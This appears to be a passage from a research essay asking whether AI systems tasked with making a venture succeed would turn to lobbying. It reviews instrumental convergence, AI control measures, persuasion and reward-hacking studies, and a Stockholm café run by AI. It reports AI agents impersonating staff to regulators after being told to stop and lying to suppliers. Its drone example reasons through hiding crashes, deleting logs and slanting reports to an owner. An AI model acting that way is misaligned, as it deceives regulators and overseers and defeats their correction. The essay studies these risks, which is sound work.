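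Others accuse AI companies of seeking strict rules instead, to keep out competitors. After Amodei called in September 2026 for leading developers to slow down together, David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, suspected "another bid for regulatory capture". Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that audits are a fixed cost that Anthropic can afford and a start-up can't, and that Amodei's essay did not mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its products did more. The article adds that some of Anthropic's investors fund AI safety groups, and that strict rules could hurt Meta, whose freely available models compete with Anthropic's. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, objects only to the word "capture", because he thinks big companies originated the rules and had no need to capture them.

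This is Stigler's theory applied to AI. The commercial motive is plausible, but the bills fit the theory less well. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and Utah's bill put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. Such rules would burden Anthropic and exempt nearly every start-up. They could still hold back a challenger that had just crossed the threshold, but not Meta, which could easily afford the audits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also argues that technology firms have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It predicts that other groups would also put pressure on an AI regulator, such as lawyers, doctors and teachers whose work AI threatens.

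Anthropic says it supports binding rules because advanced AI is dangerous enough to need them. Companies that want looser rules also give public reasons. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, as saying that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and reports his argument that conflicting state rules weigh most on small businesses. Any of these people may be sincere and still recommend what suits their companies, which in Yandle's terms would make them both bootlegger and Baptist. The better test is whether a company keeps supporting a rule after it becomes expensive for the company. Most of the rules Anthropic has supported are too new, or too far from becoming law, to have cost it much.

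## Would an AI told to make a venture succeed turn to politics?

In every case so far, people decided to do the political work. Uber's executives chose to launch without permission, and the investors behind Leading the Future chose to fund a super PAC. A founder who asks an AI system to plan a venture may hand over that choice without noticing. The argument that the system would then choose political work, at least some of the time, has four premises:

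1. The success of a technical venture depends partly on the rules it faces.
2. Those rules depend partly on what firms do about them.
3. A planner that ranks actions by their expected effect on the venture's success will rank political actions along with technical ones.
4. Nothing in the goal of making the venture succeed excludes political actions.

If all four are true, the planner will choose a political action whenever that action ranks high enough.

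The record supports the first premise strongly for ventures that need permission, such as robotaxis, and weakly for many others. The finding that most lobbying campaigns fail doesn't refute the second, because a small change in the odds can be worth paying for when the stakes are large. The other two premises, which are about AI systems rather than companies, are harder to settle. A system may never generate political options, and the goal in its instructions may not be the only thing that guides it.

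### The general argument

The last two premises come from a much broader argument about AI, applied here to business. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that a few things would help an agent reach almost any goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping their present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even an AI whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would have a reason to acquire more computers.

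Favourable regulation is useful for a narrower set of goals than the items on Bostrom's list. It would do little for an AI calculating pi, but when the goal involves a business doing well, permission to operate is as useful as money. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. An AI that lobbied for a drone company would likewise be doing a chore that serves another purpose.

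Bostrom limited his thesis to predicting which intermediate goals an agent will pursue, not which actions it will take to reach them. An agent that wants a favourable rule could, for example, petition the regulator, sue it or move the business to a country with different laws.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, called these early arguments "primarily philosophical" and offered formal models. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out what a system needs for the reasoning to apply to it. It must make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, which Carlsmith calls agentic planning. That model must also be good enough to represent what the system could gain from money, influence or other forms of power, which he calls strategic awareness. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, can plan but lacks strategic awareness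 because its model covers only the board. Internet text includes material about regulators, lobbyists and elections, and Carlsmith thinks training a system on vast amounts of such text is a poor way to keep it ignorant of its situation.

Carlsmith's list of ways an AI might seek power includes manipulating "human discourse and politics". He is worried about misaligned behaviour, which designers didn't intend and which comes from a fault in the system's objectives. The argument about ventures doesn't depend on such a fault, because an AI that lobbies because its owner wants a successful company may be doing exactly what the owner wants. The argument is therefore easier to accept than Carlsmith's, and its conclusion is much less alarming.

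### A drone-delivery venture

Suppose a start-up has a working delivery drone but is allowed to fly it only within the operator's sight. (The figures here are invented.) The founder gives an AI system $11 million to spend and asks it to make the company as valuable as possible in five years. A regulator is considering a rule that would allow longer flights. The company will be worth $150 million if the rule is adopted in time and $30 million if it isn't, and the AI estimates a 40 percent chance that it will be. If the company does nothing more, its expected value is $78 million.

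The AI considers four options:

- Better batteries would add $10 million to the company's value with or without the rule.
- An exemption request would have a 50 percent chance of success. An exemption would make the company worth $70 million instead of $30 million if the rule doesn't arrive.
- Lobbying would raise the chance of the rule by 8 percentage points.
- A campaign by the company's users would raise it by 2 points. Uber could do better than this, but a company that can barely fly has few customers to mobilise.

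| Option, taken alone | Cost | Expected gain | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better batteries | $6 million | $10 million | $4 million |
| Exemption request | $1 million | $12 million | $11 million |
| Lobbying for the rule | $3 million | $9.6 million | $6.6 million |
| User campaign | $1 million | $2.4 million | $1.4 million |

The exemption matters only if the rule fails, so the options overlap, but all four are still worth doing. Together they raise the chance of the rule to 50 percent and the company's expected value, after costs, to $99 million. Within this plan, lobbying adds $5 million to the expected value, the user campaign $1 million and the exemption request $9 million. The AI would therefore spend $5 million of its $11 million on political work, although the founder never mentioned politics.

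The result depends heavily on the price of influence. Kang estimated that spending $3 million on lobbying would change a federal energy bill's chance of passing by only 1.2 percentage points. At that rate, lobbying would add $1.2 million to this plan and cost $3 million, so the AI would leave it out for purely financial reasons. The third premise is only that a planner will compare political options with the others, and sometimes the political options will lose.

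The comparison also depends on how accurate the AI's estimates are. An AI that took the $220 return from the 2004 tax holiday at face value would lobby too much.

### Changing one assumption at a time

An owner can limit an AI's political work by changing what the AI aims for or what it can do. In a 2025 essay on how to stop AI systems from seeking power, Carlsmith calls these approaches motivation control and option control. He criticises researchers for concentrating on extreme versions of both, when most good behaviour in everyday life comes from a mixture. We try to prevent theft, for example, by teaching children that it is wrong and by locking doors.

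The table applies five such changes to the drone company.

| Change | Political options left | Expected value | Cost of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All three | $99 million | – |
| Six-month horizon | None | $78 million | $21 million |
| Engineering work only | None | $82 million | $17 million |
| Engineering work and exemption requests | Exemption request | $93 million | $6 million |
| Penalty for legal risk | All three | About $99 million | Almost nothing |
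| Founder's approval, with the user campaign refused | Exemption request and lobbying | $98 million | $1 million |

An AI that aimed only to raise revenue over the next six months would have no reason to seek an exemption or a general rule. Zoox waited eleven months for its exemption, and a general rule usually takes longer. But the AI would also have no reason to develop the new batteries if they took nine months, so the short horizon would discourage almost all investment, not just lobbying. If the founder measured success by the company's market price after six months, the AI might still have a reason to lobby, because investors would pay more for the company if the rule it wanted had become more likely.

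Carlsmith thinks AI systems with short time horizons would be safer, but he expects demand for longer horizons because people want help with long projects. One of his examples, "help this company grow over the next five years", is close to what the drone founder asked for.

Restricting the AI to engineering removes the three political options and lowers the company's expected value by $17 million. A founder who allowed exemption requests, the least controversial of the three, but not lobbying or campaigning would give up only $6 million. The restriction must limit what the AI can do, such as which accounts it can pay from and whom it can email, because a restriction written only in the instructions works only as well as the AI follows them.

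**A penalty for legal risk.** Suppose the AI has to reduce a plan's value by $20 million times the chance that the authorities will catch the company breaking the law. Registered lobbying might bring in $5 million and carry a 2 percent chance that the company is caught making a filing error. The penalty would then be $400,000, so the AI would keep lobbying in the plan.

The penalty can prevent misconduct. Suppose the AI could leave two crashes out of the exemption request, which would raise the chance of success from 50 to 70 percent, a gain worth $4 million. If there is a 10 percent chance that the regulator finds out, and the scandal would cost the company $30 million, the expected loss is $3 million. An AI that counted only money would leave out the crashes, for an expected gain of $1 million. The penalty adds another $2 million of expected cost, so the AI would report them.

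But the AI might be able to delete the flight logs and reduce the chance of discovery to 2 percent. Discovery would then cost $1 million on average, including the penalty, and the dishonest request would be worth $3 million more than the honest one. A penalty for getting caught can thus encourage better concealment. The founder could penalise the false statement itself, whether or not the regulator discovers it, but someone other than the regulator would need a way to notice it.

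**Human approval.** If the founder must approve every political action, all three options remain available and the founder decides which to use. This may cost the company very little. But if the AI's score depends on the company's eventual outcome, requiring approval can give the AI a reason to slant what it tells the founder. Suppose the founder would approve lobbying 50 percent of the time after reading a plain description and 80 percent of the time after reading a flattering one. The flattering description then raises the plan's expected value by $1.5 million.

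To avoid this, Drexler (2019) suggests in *Reframing Superintelligence* that an adviser be scored on how well an option would turn out if the client chose it, not on whether the client chooses it. Lobbying then scores $5 million however the AI describes it, so the AI gains nothing from flattery. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour AI systems that produce "perversely appealing messages", since clients may prefer an adviser that makes every plan sound good.

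### Bounded tasks, separate services and human decisions

Drexler's broader objection is that nobody needs to give an AI such an open-ended task. He thinks developers mostly build systems that provide particular services, and that discussions of advanced AI have wrongly imagined a single mind with a goal. Developers usually limit a system's purpose, actions, resources and acceptable side effects. Self-driving software, for example, drives particular cars, usually on particular streets. On this view, the drone founder should ask one system for a better battery and another for a delivery schedule, and neither system would have a reason to consider the regulator.

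This is a good answer for a founder who wants a better battery, but it is less useful to one who wants a successful company, because the company still needs permission to fly. Someone has to decide whether to spend $3 million on engineers or lobbyists, and a founder who finds AI useful for smaller decisions will be tempted to use it for this one too.

Breaking the work into services doesn't necessarily remove the planner either. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's planning with several systems. One predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings, and another generates plans that the first predicts will do well. A third predicts whether a panel of people would judge a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides it into tasks. None of these systems is trying to raise the company's earnings, but together they act like a single planner with that goal. In the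 drone example, the second system would propose lobbying, the first would give it a high score, and the third would pass it because it is legal.

The division does give the founder more places to check what the AI is doing. It is much easier to tell one of several systems to reject all political plans than to find out why a single large system favours them. Drexler also recognises that some uses of AI don't fit his picture of safe, limited services, and warns that applying broad knowledge to "unconstrained profit maximization by autonomous corporations" could create enormous risks.

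His account of medical research shows why a profit goal is different. He argues that several AI systems could automate most of the research while people supervised experiments and patient treatment, because supervision is part of the task. He lists regulatory agencies and legislatures among the supervisors. A system that maximises a company's value could try to influence those same bodies. Telling it that a regulator's approval is part of the task wouldn't prevent this, since lobbying is one way to get approval.

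People could also keep the political decisions for themselves. Drexler expects senior managers to want to keep control of strategy, and he doesn't think competition will force them to give it up. He argues that an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and that strategic decisions depend more on quality than on speed. This argument fits lobbying well, because a year-long campaign loses almost nothing if the founder spends an afternoon deciding whether to start it.

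If an AI also carried out the campaign, the founder could easily approve one letter to a regulator, but not each of 3,000 personalised messages to local officials. Carlsmith expects pressure to automate more fully as people become the slowest part of the process. The founder would probably approve the messages in bulk, and the AI would then decide much of what the company said in public. Even if people did all the lobbying, an AI that planned it would still have turned to politics.

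### Norms, and ventures that don't need politics

A planner may also care about things other than its main goal. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this objection to the general argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He says that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that something would help many agents reach their goals with the claim that those agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

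Thorstad thinks AI systems may have similar scruples. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, what it would do if it were a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It suggested sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and explained why. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an AI system would do with a budget and a deadline. Carlsmith also points out that a system can understand what people want without being motivated by it. Still, the answer shows that a system needn't interpret a goal literally, which is a problem for the fourth premise.

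The objection works much better against fraud than against lobbying. Nearly everyone condemns bank robbery, but registered lobbying is legal and many respectable companies do it. An AI could be as scrupulous as Thorstad and still recommend hiring a lobbyist. Carlsmith makes the related point that most people never try to build a billion-dollar company, because it would take too much effort for too small a chance of success, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. How much power people seek depends partly on how easy and acceptable it is to get. For a company with a large stake in a rule, legal lobbying is fairly cheap and widely accepted.

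A norm against exceeding one's role would matter more here than a norm against dishonesty. A battery engineer who realises that her company needs a new flight rule will probably tell her boss, but she won't call a senator herself. She doesn't object to lobbying, but nobody asked her to do it. An AI with the same habit would include lobbying in its plan and wait for the founder's decision. The venture could still succeed under this norm, because the founder can approve the lobbying.

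Finally, many ventures have little to gain from politics. A company that makes accounting software may never need to change a law. At the drone company's price of $3 million for an 8-percentage-point better chance of getting the rule it wants, lobbying breaks even only if the rule would change a company's value by at least $37.5 million. An AI planning a smaller business would reject lobbying, as most managers do.

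This objection limits the argument to fewer ventures without refuting it for those. If AI could do the same lobbying for $100,000, the break-even stake would fall to $1.25 million, and the argument would cover far more companies. That assumes the lobbying would stay equally effective, which is unlikely if thousands of companies started doing it at once and officials stopped reading what they sent.

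### Which political actions the argument predicts

One hardly needs the argument to predict that an AI will do legal lobbying its owner requests. If a founder asks an AI to draft a comment on a proposed drone rule, a capable system that follows instructions will draft one. The comment's quality depends on the system's skill, which the four premises don't cover.

The argument does predict legal political work that nobody asked for, and the case is strongest for suggestions. An AI with an open-ended business goal, a horizon of several years and a good knowledge of how companies work should at least mention the flight rule to the drone founder, as any competent consultant would, because a plan that left it out would be flawed.

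An AI would lobby without being asked only if it had access to money or to the company's communications and lacked an engineer's habit of checking with her boss. It may also misjudge what its owner would accept. OpenAI's employees objected to Greg Brockman's political donations although the donations were legal, and a founder might be just as unhappy to find that an AI had committed the company to a public position. People outside the company have a further reason to care, because the AI considers only the company's gains.

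To predict that the system would also deceive people or break the law, we must assume that it gives honesty and the law little weight beyond the cost of getting caught, and that it expects to gain despite that cost. Both conditions held in the drone example when the AI counted only money and the regulator had a small chance of discovering the missing crashes. Cruise's loss of its permits suggests that the second condition will often fail for a company that depends on a regulator's continuing trust. Carlsmith treats lying and stealing as behaviour that designers generally don't intend, so an AI that did either would usually be misaligned in his sense, while one that suggested a lobbyist might be working as intended.

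Thorstad argues that the fear of AI taking over the world depends on a much stronger claim, that many AI systems would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The drone company's planner is not evidence for that claim, because it stops lobbying once another dollar would earn more in the battery laboratory.

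## What AI systems have done in regulatory and political work

An AI that plans for a business may recommend lobbying and still be bad at it. Researchers have tested AI systems on parts of a lobbyist's job, mainly reading bills, drafting letters, predicting votes and persuading members of the public. There is much less evidence on whether an AI can earn an official's trust. The fullest account of an AI dealing with regulators for a business comes from a café in Stockholm, where the AI obtained permits but also wrote to officials in the names of its employer's staff.

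### Reading bills and writing to Congress

In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) ran an early test with text-davinci-003, a model OpenAI had released two months before. He gave it the title, summary and subjects of a bill in Congress, along with a company's description of its business from its annual filing. He then asked whether the bill might affect the company, and requested an explanation and a confidence rating.

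The model correctly judged whether a bill was relevant to a company in 75.1 percent of 485 pairs. Most of the bills were irrelevant to the company they were paired with, so answering "no" every time would have scored 70.9 percent, only about 20 fewer correct answers. OpenAI's previous model scored 52.2 percent, much worse than always answering "no".

When the model classified a bill as relevant, Nay prompted it to write a persuasive letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes that would help the company. One letter was for Alkermes, a drug company, about a bill that would have made the government negotiate the prices of drugs covered by Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. The letter supported the bill and even praised a provision that would let competitors license a drug if the negotiations failed. Alkermes's own lobbyists would have been very unlikely to praise that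 provision.

Nay then added to the instructions that the company wanted higher profits and less regulation, and that the letter should give broader reasons for its requests without admitting the real one. The next letter asked the government to consider the cost of research, manufacturing and marketing when negotiating prices. A person had to supply both the commercial aim and the idea of hiding it. Nay didn't test whether either letter would have persuaded a congressional office.

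Much more capable models have since replaced this one, so its scores are outdated. Nay's worry about incentives is still relevant. He expected firms to gradually reduce human oversight of AI-written letters because automation is cheaper and faster, though he also thought automation might make lobbying more affordable for charities and individual citizens.

### Predicting what politicians want

A good lobbyist knows both what a bill says and why a politician supports it. Romanian bills come with an official memorandum that gives the reasons for them. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six AI models the contents of 15 bills and asked them to write the memorandum for each. Each model wrote five memoranda per bill, 450 in total, and another AI scored how closely each one matched the original.

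Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged about 4.6 out of 5, while three of Meta's Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4. The models did well on routine bills, such as those that write European Union directives into national law, but invented plausible reasons for politically unusual ones. A lobbyist who relied on such a memorandum might prepare an argument about costs for a senator who was concerned about a hospital in his district.

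Fifteen bills is a small sample, and Lucau and Voicu acknowledge that an AI grader may miss the same things as the models it grades. The official memorandum may also leave out the sponsor's real motives, so a model's output could match it perfectly and still be wrong about the politics.

Lucau and Voicu cite a 2025 study by Kreutner and colleagues that used AI to simulate voting in the European Parliament. Its predictions achieved a weighted F1 score of 0.793, where 1 is perfect. An F1 score combines the share of predictions of a given vote that are correct with the share of actual votes of that kind that the model correctly predicts.

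That result is respectable, but it may not help a lobbyist much. Suppose 90 of 100 legislators always vote with their party. A program that looks up each party's position will be right about those 90, but the lobbyist needs to know about the other ten and what might change their minds. Lobbyists also have to forecast early, when the text of the bill may still change. According to Lucau and Voicu, AI simulations of political behaviour are also unstable and can give different answers when the researcher rewords the question.

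### Persuading the public

The strongest evidence of political skill comes from persuasion experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four of them, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in opinion with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

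AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders. The groups included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
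|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance.

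The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of roughly human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. The limits cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

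In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the non-political chat, while talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

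Other experiments found that AI can influence voters. Chen and colleagues (2026), cited by Lucau and Voicu, tested seven models on more than 19,000 people and found all of them more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. A company that wants its users to sign a petition, as Uber did, cares more about their actions than their opinions. An earlier 2026 study by Hackenburg and others found that AI could persuade people to sign petitions and donate money, but the fact-filled conversations that were best at changing opinions were less effective at getting people to act.

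The AI's text is cheap to produce, but these experiments also paid people to take part, which a political campaign can't easily do. At the study's rate of about £12 an hour, a 14-minute conversation costs £2.80. If the AI's lasting effect of 1.9 points meant 1.9 more votes per 100 conversations, each extra vote would cost nearly £150 in payments to participants. That is close to the lower end of Bombardini and Trebbi's estimate of $200 to $400 for winning a vote through campaign spending. Assuming 1.9 extra votes is generous, because many people's opinions can shift slightly without changing their vote.

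### Officials are a different audience

Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI on members of the public, and there are several reasons to expect less success with officials. One is that people who already knew more about an issue were somewhat harder for the AI to persuade. Its lead over human persuaders was 7 points among less knowledgeable participants and 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones, and a regulator who has worked on drones for ten years knows far more than almost anyone in either group.

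An official also has more to lose than a participant by changing position on a policy. A senator, unlike a participant, has to explain the change to voters and her party. Persuading her may not be enough, because a committee chair or a judge can still stop the measure.

The AI's method may also work badly in a private meeting. A senator's aide with ten minutes to spare may prefer three reliable facts to 37 claims, and can ask a colleague or a rival lobbyist to check them. If one turns out to be false, the aide may stop listening to the lobbyist who made it. The persuaders in the experiments were strangers to their audience and had no reputation to protect. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, a description that fits many successful lobbyists.

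Persuading the public still helps directly with ballot measures, such as the one Airbnb defeated in San Francisco, and it can show elected officials that a policy is popular. It would help least with a technical exemption that few voters have heard of.

### Comments and messages in bulk

People used software to flood officials with messages before AI could write convincingly. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the roughly 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies submitted millions of them under real people's names, and a college student who supported net neutrality submitted 7.7 million under invented names.

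Language models can make such comments harder to detect because they can word each one differently. In a 2019 experiment that Nay cites, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a model to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of all the comments on the plan. When Weiss asked people to distinguish them from human comments, they did no better than guessing. He then withdrew the generated comments.

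Hackenburg and colleagues write that by 2026, political campaigns and covert influence operations were reportedly using AI to hold text conversations with voters. In all these cases, people chose the aim and used the software to produce messages in large numbers.

Officials learn less from the number of messages they receive once they know how little effort each one took. A mayor who gets a handwritten letter can infer that somebody cared enough to spend an hour on it. The emails that Uber's riders sent in New York took much less effort, but each still needed a real rider to press a button. If a program can send 20,000 different emails without any riders, the mayor learns nothing by counting them. Officials may then give more attention to people they can identify, which would favour established lobbyists and trade associations.

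US agencies must address the comments they receive, so an AI that finds a real flaw in a proposed rule could influence it with a single comment. An AI could also submit false claims that take an agency weeks to check.

### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, tests AI systems by giving them "real tools and real money" (Brooks, 2026, *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish*). One of its early tests put Anthropic's Claude in charge of a vending-machine business. Claude promised customers refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get better terms.

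Andon then opened a shop in San Francisco. It gave an AI called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. Fortune (2026) reported that Andon formally employs the two full-time workers and guarantees their pay.

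For its next experiment, Andon rented a café in Stockholm and gave the lease to an AI called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. Andon told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details itself and ask for any new tools it needed. The café opened in mid-April 2026.

The AI read the lease and listed tasks that included registering the café as a food business and getting the landlord's approvals, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. It also arranged electricity and internet, found suppliers, hired two baristas and obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating. Andon's instruction was about profit, and the AI identified much of the regulatory work a profitable café would need. This is a modest real example of instrumental action, though any competent manager would have done the same.

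The AI applied for an outdoor seating permit through the Stockholm police's online service, which didn't require BankID, the electronic identity that Swedes use to sign official forms. It included a sketch of the seating that it had generated without ever having seen the street. The police sent the application back for revision and later approved it, according to Andon's account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Willison, a software developer, argues that it is unethical to waste the time of police and suppliers who never agreed to take part in an experiment. He thinks a person should check anything such an AI sends to outsiders.

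The AI also wrote to the city's alcohol licensing department under the name of an Andon employee. According to PYMNTS, it reasoned that officials would reply faster to a human. Andon told it to stop, but it did so again under another colleague's name.

Nobody had asked the café's AI to impersonate anyone. It deceived a regulator only to get a quicker reply, whereas the AI in the drone example, which counted only money, would hide two crashes to gain an exemption worth millions. The café's AI may have followed its goal too single-mindedly, forgotten the instruction, or read it as applying only to the first employee's name. Hanna Petersson of Andon blamed forgetting for some of the AI's repeated orders, saying that it can keep only a limited amount of text in view and then "completely forgets" what it has bought. An owner would need a different remedy for each of these problems, but an instruction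 alone was too weak a safeguard against any of them.

Outsiders cannot easily check Andon's description of the experiment. Some readers on Hacker News, a technology forum, suspected that people had done much more of the work than the company admitted. An Andon employee lives near the café and helps with the till and technical problems, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Andon benefits from publicity but has less reason to invent a story about its AI deceiving a regulator.

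The café has done badly. By June, only 18,486 of its original 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) remained, though much of the money had gone on one-time costs. Andon had by then replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which one barista found more controlling. Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that in November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

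The AI's dealings with officials consisted of paperwork asking them to apply existing rules to one café. There is no sign that it tried to change a rule, though it might have had a reason to, because Sweden's alcohol law required places with an alcohol permit to also serve food, and the café had no stove. Parliament was already abolishing that requirement, according to Verksamt, the Swedish government's website for businesses, but nothing connects the AI to the change.

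None of these cases is an example of an AI starting a lobbying campaign unasked. Evidence that one had done so would have to include its instructions and the messages it exchanged with its owners, because a letter to a regulator looks the same whether the idea came from the AI or from a person.

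## Whether training would teach an AI political skill

The café's AI got its permits by following existing rules. Changing a rule takes further skills, such as drafting amendments, forecasting votes and earning officials' trust. An AI could learn these skills in three ways, even if its developer never set out to teach them. Language models start by learning to predict vast amounts of text, much of it about politics, so the AI could imitate the political work described there. Reinforcement learning on business outcomes could strengthen whatever political work helped a company. The AI could also apply what it had learned from related tasks, such as negotiating or looking for loopholes.

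### Imitating the human record

Governments publish bills, hearing transcripts and comments on proposed rules, and journalists and academics describe how companies tried to change those bills and rules. A model that predicts this text well will have learned what a comment to an agency looks like, which committee handles taxes and why a senator might care about a factory.

The record has large gaps, though. Lobbyists' private conversations with aides rarely reach the internet, so imitation should teach drafting better than it teaches what to say in a meeting. The record's bias towards famous winners could also lead a model to overestimate what lobbying achieves. But the record also includes ordinary professional habits, such as checking with one's boss before writing to a senator, and imitation could teach those too.

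### Finding loopholes for a score

In the most relevant experiment on reinforcement learning, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained on a score inside a set of rules will find the loopholes in those rules. They ran the test because models can hack rewards, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose, and a regulation resembles a score in that it sets measurable conditions and leaves much of its purpose unstated.

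The researchers built 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two come from real regulations on subjects such as insider share sales, drug patents and airline tickets. For these, they removed the amendments that regulators later made to close loopholes, and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 systems are invented, with planted loopholes. The last 20 move those invented systems into fictional worlds, such as a magical academy, so that a model can't rely on training data about real institutions.

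The trained model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose weights are publicly available. For each rule system, it was given the rules, its role and how points were awarded, and it wrote six plans in ordinary language. In the airline system, for example, a traveller earned a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then matched each plan to a fixed list of possible actions, worked out the consequences from fixed rules and calculated a score. Qwen was not given the list of actions or the rules for their consequences, and was not told to look for loopholes.

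Whenever a plan successfully used a loophole, the program wrote a patch to close it and added the patch to the rules for the next round. A plan that relied on the old trick then earned nothing. Training lasted ten rounds, for a total of 60 plans per system. The reward for a plan was

reward = e + q

where q is the plan's rank within its group of six, on a scale from 0 to 1. The value of e is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it is valid but doesn't. A plan that breaks a patch gets a total reward of 0.

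Suppose the best score so far is 100. Two of the six plans break a patch, and the others score 20, 50, 80 and 120. If the four valid plans have evenly spaced ranks, the rewards are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.83, 1.17 and 2, with an average of 0.75. Training makes plans with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely, so it gives the largest push towards whatever produced the score of 120. The push would be just as large if that plan had scored 12,000, so the model learns which plan is better but not how much a loophole is worth.

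Liu and colleagues compared training with three ways of searching without training, each using the same number of plans. The first generated all 60 plans at once. The second repeatedly prompted the model with the growing list of patches. The third, an evolutionary method, combined and altered the best plans. The table shows the share of loopholes in the answer key that each method found.

| Method | Real regulations | Invented rules | Fictional worlds |
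|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| 60 plans at once | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

On the real regulations, 90.85 percent of the trained model's strategies matched a loophole that regulators later closed, compared with 79 to 84 percent for the other methods. One airline plan combined several tricks, such as booking a cheaper connecting flight and leaving the airport at the layover. It matched nine of the ten later amendments.

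Training helped, but the untrained model already found more than half of the real loopholes in a single batch, only 7.5 percentage points fewer than the trained model. This suggests that most of the skill came from imitation. The gap between training and repeated prompting was larger, but it is weaker evidence of what training adds, because repeated prompting did worse than simply writing 60 plans.

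Reinforcement learning also didn't lead on either invented set, and in the fictional worlds it came third. Liu and colleagues explain that an invented system centres on one planted loophole, which most methods find early, while a real regulation has many, so it helps to keep searching. Another possible explanation is that Qwen's original training data described the real loopholes, and reinforcement learning helped the model draw on it. On drug patents, the patches from the trained model's early plans matched a 2003 law and then a 2013 Supreme Court ruling. Later ones matched reforms that Congress has considered but not passed. The sequence is impressive, but people had already written about all of those reforms.

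Memory is a less likely explanation for the gains of a model trained only on the real regulations and then tested on the invented ones. Its best version found over 15 percentage points more loopholes than a model trained directly on the invented rules, though choosing the best version may exaggerate the margin. This is still the strongest evidence here for transfer, because the model improved at finding loopholes in rules it had not practised on.

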